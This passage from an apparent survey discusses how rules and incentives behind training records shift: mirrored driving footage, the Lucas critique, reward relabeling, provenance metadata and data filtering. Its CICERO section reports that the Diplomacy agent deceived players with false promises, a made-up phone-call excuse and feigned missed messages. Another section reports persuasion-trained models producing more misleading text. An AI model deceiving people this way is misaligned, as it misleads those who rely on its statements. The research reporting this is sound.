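A developer who has only American recordings can also flip the videos left to right, so that traffic appears on the left. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tried this with PilotNet, a neural network that predicts the steering angle from a camera image. They trained four models on US footage, either original or mirrored, and tested them on highways in Queensland, Australia. Two of the models were also fine-tuned on local footage from a set of 30,000 frames. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error.

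| Training footage | Typical steering error | Correlation with the driver's steering |
|---|---|---|
| US | 18.5° | −0.18 |
| Mirrored US | 30.5° | −0.47 |
| US, then Australian | 2.0° | 0.22 |
| Mirrored US, then Australian | 1.9° | 0.44 |

Training on mirrored footage alone made the errors much worse. Mehraban and colleagues blame details that flipping spoils, such as road signs with backward text. Another possibility is that the steering angles no longer matched the images, since the paper describes flipping the images but does not mention reversing the angles. If the angles stayed the same, a right bend looked like a left bend after flipping but was still paired with steering to the right, so the model learned to steer the wrong way. A correlation of −0.47 would fit that explanation. However, it can't fully account for the errors, because the model trained on unflipped footage also did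 very badly. Differences between the cameras or the cars may have contributed.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the error, whichever footage the model was trained on first. Training first on mirrored footage lowered the mean squared error by a further 16%, or by 7% in a second network, ResNet. Mirroring therefore helped a little as preparation for local data but could not replace it. The test covered only highways, where the road is mostly straight and low error is easy to achieve.

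Mirroring a recording to correct the side of the road can also make it wrong about other traffic rules, and other kinds of rewriting can have the same problem. When an American driver turns right on a red light, the mirrored recording shows a driver turning left on red, which is illegal in Britain.

### Labeling each recording with its city

In *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) left the recordings unchanged and tagged each with its city. They trained AnyD, their driving policy, on about 245,000 examples from ten American cities and Singapore. It uses a front camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command and the city label to predict the car's positions over the next 2.5 seconds.

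AnyD converts the image into 512 visual features and uses the label to decide how much weight each feature gets, rather than only appending the label to the input. Three parallel modules, called heads, each produce a set of weights, and the network mixes the three sets. Cities with similar driving can therefore share most of what the network learns. An extra loss term pushes the network to use similar mixes for examples from the same city and different mixes for different cities. Another loss term pushes the path predicted for the actual command to be closer to the driver's path than the paths predicted for the other commands.

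Without the label, the predicted positions were off by 1.16 meters on average. Appending the label reduced the error only slightly, to 1.14 meters. Changing how the network used the label helped more. The feature weighting reduced the error to 1.09 meters, and the extra loss terms brought it to 1.05.

It is less clear that AnyD learned traffic rules. If rules were the main benefit, Singapore, the only city with left-hand traffic, should have gained the most. Its error fell from 1.10 to 1.03, which is less than the average gain, and an earlier policy without labels had an error of 1.01 there. The label helped Singapore more in a variant that trained on each city's data separately and merged the results, lowering the error from 0.95 to 0.82. But a city label can also help with scenery, street layout or camera type. Miami, which has tropical scenery and ordinary American traffic rules, also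 developed a distinctive mix of heads.

The label seems to affect which side of the road the network attends to. When Zhu and colleagues gave the network the same image with a Boston label and then a Singapore label, its attention moved from the middle and right of the image to the left. They also tested AnyD in three simulated towns, one converted to left-hand traffic and another given more aggressive drivers and pedestrians. AnyD's driving score, which combines the distance completed with a penalty for infractions, was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for an earlier policy without labels. The two policies also differ in design, so the label may account for only part of the improvement.

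### Rules that the road does not show

A policy can infer which side of the road to drive on relatively easily, because lane markings, parked cars and oncoming traffic all reveal it. Other rules leave much less evidence. Zhu and colleagues point out that drivers may turn right on red in San Francisco but not in New York City, and the intersections can look alike. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, a custom called the "Pittsburgh left". A lane map doesn't show this custom, and Wang and colleagues list local driving culture among the things NOMAD struggles to capture. When a policy learns such behavior from pooled recordings, the mixture formula applies, and the policy needs a label, local experience or the text of the rule.

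A language model can use the local driver's handbook to adapt a driving plan to local rules. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) describes a system that takes in a plan, the handbook, and descriptions of the scene and of anything unexpected. In one example, the plan is to turn right in New York City, and someone honks. OpenAI's GPT-4 reduces the situation to one or two keywords, the system uses them to find the relevant paragraphs in the handbook, and GPT-4 writes a new plan. This requires no recordings from the city, but it covers only written rules. The new plan is in words, so another system has to turn it into steering and braking.

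*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) uses handbooks for both training and testing. Each country's handbook has 20 sections, on topics such as turning on red, pedestrian priority and box junctions. The researchers replace the country's name with "this country", which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorized facts about the country instead of applying the rules it has been given.

Customs about giving way are harder to write down. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained a simulated pedestrian in traffic where drivers did not yield to pedestrians, then moved it to a setting with slower, lighter traffic and drivers who yielded much more. The pedestrian had few collisions there even before further training. After further training, it was less likely to hesitate, turn back or run, and it walked across more directly. Collision counts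 alone would not have shown most of this mismatch. The study did not test the more dangerous move, from drivers who yield to drivers who don't.

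## Records made under other incentives

A developer who knows when and where someone made a record can usually look up the laws that applied, but incentives are harder to recover. A salesperson on commission and one on a fixed salary may describe the same vacuum cleaner differently, and a transcript of the call rarely shows how the company paid them. A commission can also be any percentage, so the payoff at deployment may differ from all those behind the records and may produce behavior that nobody has recorded.

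### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem when governments began using statistical models, fitted to past data, to compare policies they had not tried. The economist Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons are invalid however well the model fits the past. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The model's equations summarize how people decide, such as how much firms invest at a given price.
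2. People choose what is best for them given what they expect, and that includes what they expect the government to do.
3. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the best choice.

A new policy therefore changes the equations, so equations fitted under the old policy cannot forecast the new policy's effects. Lucas replaced the fixed behavioral parameters θ of earlier models with θ(λ), parameters that depend on the policy rule λ.

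One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100, interest is 14% a year, the machine loses 15% of its value each year, and the credit is 10% of the price. A year's use costs the firm the price plus interest, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year. While the credit is available, used machines also sell for 10% less, because buyers can get new ones at a discount. The temporary credit in the table lasts one year and then stays off for five years on average, so when it is off, it has a one-in-five chance of returning the next year.

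| Credit | Price paid, with interest | Expected value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never offered | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Temporary, now on | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| Temporary, now off | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by $2.90. When the temporary credit switches on, the cost falls by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much, because firms hurry to buy before it ends. In Lucas's model the amount of equipment firms want changes in proportion to this cost, so a forecaster who treats the temporary credit as permanent will underestimate its effect by the same factor. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but the rates and the factor of 4.5 are Lucas's. He added that the factor would probably be smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

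A machine-learning model trained on purchases made under a permanent credit would make the same mistake. The price and the credit look the same in both cases, but the buyer's expectation differs, and the records omit it. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018) notes that predictive models usually contain no description of what people are trying to achieve, and so may fail to predict how they react to new incentives. Good test scores do not reveal this problem. Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast well in the short term, since the equations fail only when the policy changes.

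The premise about expectations is the easiest to dispute, because people may not notice a small change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites economists who argue that the public can take a long time to learn of a modest policy change, and that past responses remain a usable guide until then. Lucas had already considered a version of this argument and called it misleading, because some changes, such as an openly temporary tax surcharge, alter behavior at once. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), past responses also carry over if policy affects people only through the expected path of a policy instrument, such as the interest rate.

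### Reusing records under a new payoff

Even when people acted for reasons that no longer apply, a developer can learn from the consequences of their actions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn reward, makes this possible through reward relabeling. The developer keeps each transition (the state, the action and the next state), replaces the old reward with what the transition would earn under the new rules, and trains a new policy on the result.

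*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a maintenance crew that replaces a machine at nine inspections in ten, whatever its condition. A good machine that the crew leaves alone has an even chance of being worn at the next inspection. Suppose the crew earned a fee for each replacement, and the owner now wants to minimize costs instead. A replacement costs $400, and running a worn machine until the next inspection costs $1,000. In the long run, 1,000 inspections would look like this:

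| Machine | Action | Next inspection | Records | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Replace | Good | 853 | Fee | −$400 |
| Good | Keep | Good or worn, equally often | 95 | None | $0 |
| Worn | Replace | Good | 47 | Fee | −$400 |
| Worn | Keep | Worn | 5 | None | −$1,000 |

A policy that imitates the crew costs the owner about $365 per inspection. A better policy, worked out from the relabeled records, is to replace only worn machines. The machine is then worn at a third of inspections, and the average cost falls to $133. The crew's log contains everything needed to work out this policy, even though the crew never followed it.

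Relabeling is valid only if the dynamics are unchanged, meaning that the same action in the same state leads to each next state with the same probability as before. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states this as an assumption. The assumption is reasonable for machines, which wear out at the same rate whatever the crew earns, but it can fail when the next state depends on other people. For example, customers who learn that a shop has stopped paying commission may believe its staff more and respond differently to the same sales pitch. The Lucas critique then applies to the transitions as well as to the actions.

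The data must also include the actions that the new policy needs. If the crew had replaced the machine at every inspection, the log would contain no evidence of how quickly a good machine wears. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem, known as coverage, the central challenge of learning from fixed data.

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) used a simulated walking robot to measure how much coverage matters. They collected one dataset from an agent learning to stand and another from an agent exploring without a task. They then relabeled both datasets for standing, walking, running and flipping, and trained policies on each. Averaged over the four tasks, policies trained on the exploratory data performed 106% better than those trained on the standing agent's data. The standing agent's data worked well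 for standing but transferred poorly to the other tasks. Human records are probably more like the standing agent's data, since people act for their own payoffs and seldom try things at random.

The developer also needs a new reward that a program can compute, and *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a strong assumption. A program can score the size of a repair bill much more easily than the honesty of a sales call.

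A developer who doesn't know the old payoff can try to infer it with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the recorded behavior a sensible choice. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) used this method to decide which task each piece of past experience was most useful for, which sped up learning in simulated tasks. With human records, the developer has to assume something about how people choose, usually that they come close to the best choice given what they know. Even then, several payoffs may fit the records. A crew that replaces nearly every machine may be earning a fee for each one, or it may be afraid of being blamed for a breakdown, and abolishing the fee would change its behavior only in the first case.

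### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. They negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, and betrayal is a normal part of the game. A language model trained on these negotiations learns how people talk when a well-timed lie can help them win.

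Meta built CICERO to play Diplomacy against people. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe training its language model on records from the website webDiplomacy.net. The dataset had 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in all. The developers had found that they needed human data because an earlier agent trained only by self-play did badly in games with several people, as its play did not fit their norms and expectations.

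To control what the model would say, the developers labeled each training message with an intent, a list of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. To produce these labels, they trained a second model to read the conversation up to each message and predict what the two players would do if they had just reached an agreement. If they had used the players' actual moves instead, any promise of support that was followed by an attack would have been labeled with the attack, and the model would have learned to write promises when planning attacks.

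Lies could still distort those predictions, so the developers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from the second model's training data. To find these turns, they estimated how likely someone was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The model that wrote the messages still trained on the deceptive ones, which were now labeled with the moves promised in them.

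During play, a planning module chose CICERO's moves and passed them to the language model as the intent. The planner aimed for a high score but, like NOMAD in the driving experiments, was subject to a KL penalty for departing from human behavior. The language model then wrote what a player with those plans might say. In a test on 126 game situations, expert players judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

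Hostile plans were a weak point because the records contain few honest messages from people who intended to attack the recipient. People rarely tell a victim about an attack in advance.

CICERO also filtered its messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense. Another filter rejected messages that made the intended moves seem less likely, and caught 65% of the mismatches in a test. A third rejected messages it estimated would weaken CICERO's position, for example by revealing its plans to an enemy.

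CICERO averaged a score of 25.8% in 40 anonymous online games, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

### Deception in CICERO's games

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts in *AI Deception* and disputed this claim. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and once England believed this, told Germany they were ready to attack. In another case, CICERO went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

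These are selected cases, so they do not show how often CICERO deceived people. Park and colleagues also list training on "truthful" data among the safeguards that failed, but the developers used that data only to train the model that assigned intents.

In Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, reports that CICERO went silent when it planned to betray a player. Any honest message would have hurt its chances, so the filter rejected every candidate. CICERO also went silent when it planned a move that would merely annoy an ally, and on the next turn it often apologized for not having seen the ally's message in time. The ally often believed this and went on cooperating. Zijlstra presumes that the excuse came from the training data, where players say this after a silence.

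The intents help explain why this happened. They described moves on the board, so they gave the model little guidance for statements about a missed message or a phone call, and it wrote what players in the records tend to write. The promise to England is harder to explain because it did concern moves. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO cannot have just changed its plan, since it had already agreed with Germany on the attack. That argument isn't conclusive, because CICERO recomputed its plans after every message and could have switched back and forth.

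*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports 24 new games with 69 human players, who knew that they would face a machine. CICERO won 20 of the games. An automatic detector compared the moves that players promised with the moves they made. The detector found broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people, about half the rate of 1.5% in people's messages to each other. However, only about half of the detector's findings were correct, and it could not catch false statements about anything other than moves.

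The players, however, judged 14.4% of CICERO's messages to be lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people (7.1%). But they were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies in the 2,276 messages between humans. Overall, the evidence suggests that CICERO kept its promises about moves more often than people did, but not that it was honest in general.

The players also marked their own lies, which made up about 5% of their messages to CICERO and 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that CICERO does not hold grudges. If they are right, the players treated CICERO differently from how people in the original records treated opponents who might take revenge.

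### Models trained to win over an audience

Advertisements, campaign statements and social media posts also come from settings where a false statement can benefit whoever makes it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training a model on text that an audience preferred. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates, and posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions of each text and picked one.

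In one training method, the researchers kept the version that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to reproduce it. This is ordinary imitation learning on records that an audience has selected. In the other method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts for misrepresentation or disinformation, with the product description, biography or article for comparison. These are the results for the method with comments:

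| Text | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

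False or misleading text became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on news posts. Some of the paired figures in the abstract come from different models, with Llama's gain in votes listed beside Qwen's rise in disinformation. Llama's news posts became more accurate and won more often, so success with this audience did not always require falsehood.

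The increases may be partly because the audience saw only the competing texts, with no product description or article to check them against. An invented detail could therefore win votes as easily as a true one. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the description did not mention silicone. Graded training tasks can create a similar incentive when a program rewards code for passing tests, whether or not the code does its job.

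Persuasion may not account for all of the increase in misleading pitches. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead but hardly won more often, so some of the increase may come from further training on the model's own writing. The main comparison is with the untrained model, so it cannot separate the two effects. The gain in persuasiveness does seem real, since people who compared Llama's pitches from before and after training chose the new version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

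Reward relabeling could in principle make such records useful for training an honest writing assistant. A developer could keep the pitches, score them for accuracy instead of sales, and train on the new scores. Coverage would be sufficient in this experiment, since the checker found nothing misleading in more than 97% of the sales pitches, and the developer could check each pitch against the product description. But advertisements collected from the web usually come without a reliable description of the product, so the developer would have no way to compute the new reward.

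## Finding out under which rules a record was made

To filter, rewrite or tag records, a developer needs to know which rules each one was made under, but few records include this information. The developer has to infer it from what is known about the record's provenance, meaning who made it, where, when and why. Most provenance information exists for other purposes, such as helping a crawler find a page or telling people who may copy it, so it is often poorly suited to this task.

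### Web address, dates and country

A crawler downloads each web page from its address, so every newly crawled page has a known address. The address can identify a court, a newspaper or a forum, and with it many of the rules that applied there. But it only shows where the crawler found the text. RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, excludes all pages from wikipedia.org, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that it still contains Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Addresses also disappear when people merge and repackage datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models, and its volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to find out where the text came from.

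The crawl date is just as easy to get, but it only gives the latest date someone could have written the text. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sorted a corpus into two-year periods by crawl date and warned that each period may include older documents.

The creation date would be more useful, but timestamps on most web documents are missing or untrustworthy, according to *AD3* (Ray, Dasgupta and Talukdar, 2019). A common substitute is the date when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first recorded the address. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that this date exists for about 65% of the addresses in C4, which comes from a 2019 crawl. In a sample of a million addresses, 92% of the dates fell between 2011 and 2019, and some of the rest were 10 to 20 years older than the crawl. The date is often too late because the Archive finds many pages months after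 their creation. It can also be too early if someone has since rewritten the page at the same address.

A web address ending such as .de can indicate the country, but .com and .org are used everywhere. Language is a weak substitute, because people write German in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which have different tenancy laws. It can also point to the wrong continent. When datasets included languages of the Global South, Mahari and colleagues found that the text nearly always came from North American or European creators and websites, although they say this is hard to measure precisely.

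### Old text on new pages

Suppose a property blog publishes a guide for German tenants in June 2025 and copies section 574b of the Civil Code from an old handbook, including the written-objection rule that had lapsed that January. A crawler collects the page in March 2026.

| Signal | What the developer finds | Version of the law it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | A blog ending in .com | Neither |
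| Crawl date | March 2026 | New |
| Date on the page | June 2025 | New |
| First date in the Internet Archive | July 2025 | New |
| Language | German | Neither |
| Wording of the section | "schriftlich" (in writing) | Old |

All three dates suggest the wrong version. They all date the page rather than the text, so they are not independent evidence. A developer who multiplied their likelihood ratios would only become more confident in the wrong version. A 2026 tag would then associate the old rule with the new period.

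Comparing a record's text with dated versions of a statute can show which version it quotes. Cheng and colleagues did this for Wikipedia, matching each copy they found to the monthly version that needed the fewest character changes. The method also works for software manuals and anything else with a public version history. It can't date a lawyer's email that follows an old rule without quoting it.

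Cheng and colleagues also measured how such copies affect a model. For each month from April 2016 to April 2023, they collected a version of each of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, which may differ from the cutoff its developer states.

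The Pile, an open corpus, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it had the lowest perplexity on versions of the articles from around that month. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy from March 2023, but these models had the lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019.

One reason is that new crawls contain a lot of old text. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The other reason is that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions therefore often appeared several times, while articles in the official 2023 copy typically appeared once. But better deduplication doesn't necessarily help. The Pile's makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an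 earlier effective cutoff than one trained on the original.

In the mixture formula, the effective cutoff shows which period has the most weight. It doesn't show which version a model would use in an answer. The models in the study are also old now. In Cheng and colleagues' example of the practical risk, someone asks for tax advice from a model that has a stated cutoff of 2023 but mostly learned the 2022 tax code. A newer test, *LLMLagBench* (2025), looks for the date after which a model stops answering questions about events correctly, which was late 2024 for xAI's Grok-4. But a model could know the news of 2024 and still fit a 2019 version of a much-copied text best.

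### Author, license, platform rules and purpose

Sites that host datasets usually name a creator, but this is often whoever compiled the text rather than whoever wrote it. Academic organizations contributed to 69% of the datasets that Mahari and colleagues traced, while the most common sources of the text were encyclopedias and social media. A copyright notice would at least name the rights holder. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 1,015 datasets labeled as allowing almost any reuse, and only 2.3% had both a copyright notice and the text of the license.

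A license governs who may reuse a record, so it is little evidence of the rules the record's author followed. Licenses are still the best-studied example of how labels go missing or wrong, because an auditor can often look up the original license. Mahari and colleagues looked up the licenses for their 1,858 datasets and compared them with the licenses listed on three sites. They sorted licenses by whether they allow commercial use, non-commercial use or only academic use, and put datasets without a license in a fourth category.

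| Site | No license shown | Same category as the auditors found | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The auditors themselves found no license for 31% of the datasets, so more than half of the missing labels were recoverable. The last column includes some missing labels because the auditors counted a blank as too permissive if the real license was restrictive. For example, they found 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, listed 217 of these with no license and 122 as open to commercial use. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code license for its data license.

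Later audits examined whether license labels survived reuse. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 paths from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared license. When the dataset had no license, the model still declared one in 88.8% of cases. Permissive licenses survived the whole path 95.1% of the time, while every restrictive category survived less than 7% of the time. Labels for country or date could degrade in the same way, as people who repackage the data fill blanks with defaults that look like recorded values.

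A platform's rules include its terms of service and its robots.txt file, which gives instructions to crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of 14,000 web domains, reports inconsistencies and omissions between the two. Both are easy to collect, but the parts auditors study concern who may copy the pages. The norms for what members write are harder to find, since members often enforce them by voting. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) reports that votes on Reddit's r/relationship_advice favor direct, morally certain advice to leave the relationship. A developer who read only the forum's written rules could easily miss this preference.

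A dataset's stated purpose normally comes from its documentation, if it has any. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey in which only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a documentation page. The stated purpose is also usually the compiler's, which may differ from that of the people recorded. A researcher may collect sales calls to study customer service, for example, but the salespeople were trying to earn a commission.

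### Labels from a classifier or language model

When the metadata is missing, a program can guess the regime from the text. Document dating is an established task, which *It's High Time* (2025) describes as estimating a document's year or month from its contents. An early method from 2006 used words whose frequency changes over time, and later methods use neural networks. These methods should work better on a news report than on the tenancy guide, where one word is the only sign of the old law.

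Language models can also judge whether a text follows a community's norms. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) used Meta's Llama 3 to judge whether replies in online health communities followed norms such as the use of coded language. The model received each norm's definition and some examples. Measured against expert-checked labels for 50 replies per norm, its precision, recall and combined F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

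Scores like these can hide a systematic error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters, mainly on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Most comments had four raters, and the researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. By that rule, 7.6% were toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters and called 22% toxic.

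Much of the difference came from the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Yue and Vance tested whether the word itself was the cause by changing "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread. The share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

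People say "you" more often when they reply to each other, so the error would change a developer's conclusions about a community. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas by the raters' labels it falls by 0.12. Filtering by Haiku's labels would disproportionately remove back-and-forth conversation. The study's error rates imply that the raters would consider more than three quarters of the removed comments non-toxic.

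Better instructions did not solve the problem. The false rise grew when the researchers told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and when they showed it the comment being answered. When they then asked about each forum's own standard, such as personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages or hate speech on Gab, Haiku still flagged acceptable comments with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than those without it.

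Choosing the labeler that agrees best with people doesn't solve the problem either. When the models flagged as many comments as the raters did, Haiku agreed with the raters more than Google's Gemma did (0.31 versus 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling.

The raters were crowd workers who saw each comment in isolation and may not have shared the norms of the people who wrote the comments. The study therefore mainly shows a model replacing the raters' norms with its own. Some of the evidence is closer to the community's norms, because Haiku's false alarms also rose with depth among the 819,777 non-toxic comments that the platform's moderators had approved. Yue and Vance recommend correcting the model's results with human labels on a sample. About a thousand labels were enough to rule out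 Haiku's rising trend, but labels meant to recover a community's norms would have to come from its members.

### What developers have to disclose

A developer who crawls the web can store the address and date of every page, but anyone who builds on another developer's model depends on what that developer publishes about its training data, which is often nothing. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training datasets in the field meant for them, according to Jewitt and colleagues.

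In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

- the names of large public datasets, with links where available
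- the months in which the developer's crawlers collected data
- the kinds of websites crawled and their geographical and linguistic characteristics
- the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer
- the languages in the data, and regional or demographic characteristics where this information is readily available

The summaries contain too little information to work out which rules a record was made under, or even what share of the records was made under each set of rules. Their dates are collection dates, which, like crawl dates, don't show when the text was written. Developers don't have to disclose how much text came from each source, and they give the total only as a broad range. The middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For commercially licensed data, they need only state whether it is text, images,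 audio or video. A summary could show that a developer crawled a German legal site between 2020 and 2026, but not how much of the site's advice predates the 2025 change. The Commission's main aim was to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights without exposing trade secrets.

Compliance was also slow at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five such documents, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The one for Microsoft's Phi-4 was not labeled as a summary under the Act and scored 33% for transparency. The best, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93%. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers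 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The developers of the Polish model Bielik came closest to stating which rules their data was recorded under. In an optional comments field, they described the data as based on Polish and EU legal and administrative material.

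## Filtering by content and by date

A developer who knows, at least roughly, which rules governed each record can remove the records that don't fit. Developers usually filter insults, obscenity and poor writing out of web text, so most filtering experiments concern these rather than outdated laws. The results are still relevant because toxicity depends partly on community norms. For example, a post that was ordinary on an anonymous forum would be unacceptable from a company's assistant.

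### Scores and thresholds

A filter gives each document a score, usually from a classifier, and removes every document on one side of a threshold. Classifiers make mistakes, so the filter keeps some unwanted documents and removes some good ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

In the earlier example with 700 records from regime A and 300 from B, a filter that misjudged 10% of each kept 340 records, of which 21% were wrong for B. Suppose a stricter filter catches 99% of A's records but also removes 40% of B's. It keeps 7 records from A and 180 from B, so fewer than 4% of the remaining records are wrong, but the developer loses 120 of the 300 records they wanted. This is a reasonable tradeoff only if B's records are plentiful, which they aren't just after a rule changes.

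The score is also only a substitute for what the developer cares about. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on forum comments that annotators had labeled, so its scores reflect the annotators' norms. A typical quality classifier measures how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Longpre and colleagues found that computer code and biomedical articles score low on this measure.

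### Toxicity and quality filters

Besides their experiment on the age of data, Longpre and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on C4. They removed documents at several thresholds, trained a model on the text left at each one, and fine-tuned each model to answer questions on subjects from biomedicine to common sense. The last column compares each model's average score with that of a model trained on all the text.

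| Text removed | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, mildest filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, medium filter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, strictest filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, medium filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

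The researchers note that toxicity filtering may lower scores because it leaves less data. The smaller amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the medium quality filter removed slightly more text than the medium toxicity filter and still raised scores.

Toxicity filters also involve a trade-off between avoiding toxic text and recognizing it. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing, but they were the worst at recognizing toxicity in other people's writing, which a moderation tool has to do. On every recognition test, the best model was one whose developers had removed the least toxic text from the training data instead of the most toxic.

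Quality filters made models about 2% better at recognizing toxic text but also more likely to write it. One likely reason is that high-quality text isn't always polite. The books in the Pile, for example, are well edited but contain a lot of profanity and sex. Removing them, 7% of the corpus, lowered the model's score for writing toxic text by 6.2% and its score for recognizing it by 1.3%. But removing the highest-quality text from C4 also made models write more toxic text, and a single quality score can't explain both results.

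The classifier's score was a poor predictor of which subjects would benefit from filtering. The mildest quality filter improved answers to academic and biomedical questions by more than 6%, although the classifier ranks such text low, and worsened answers about books, which the classifier ranks high. A developer who filters by regime should expect similar surprises, and can find them only by training and testing models.

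### Whose text the filters remove

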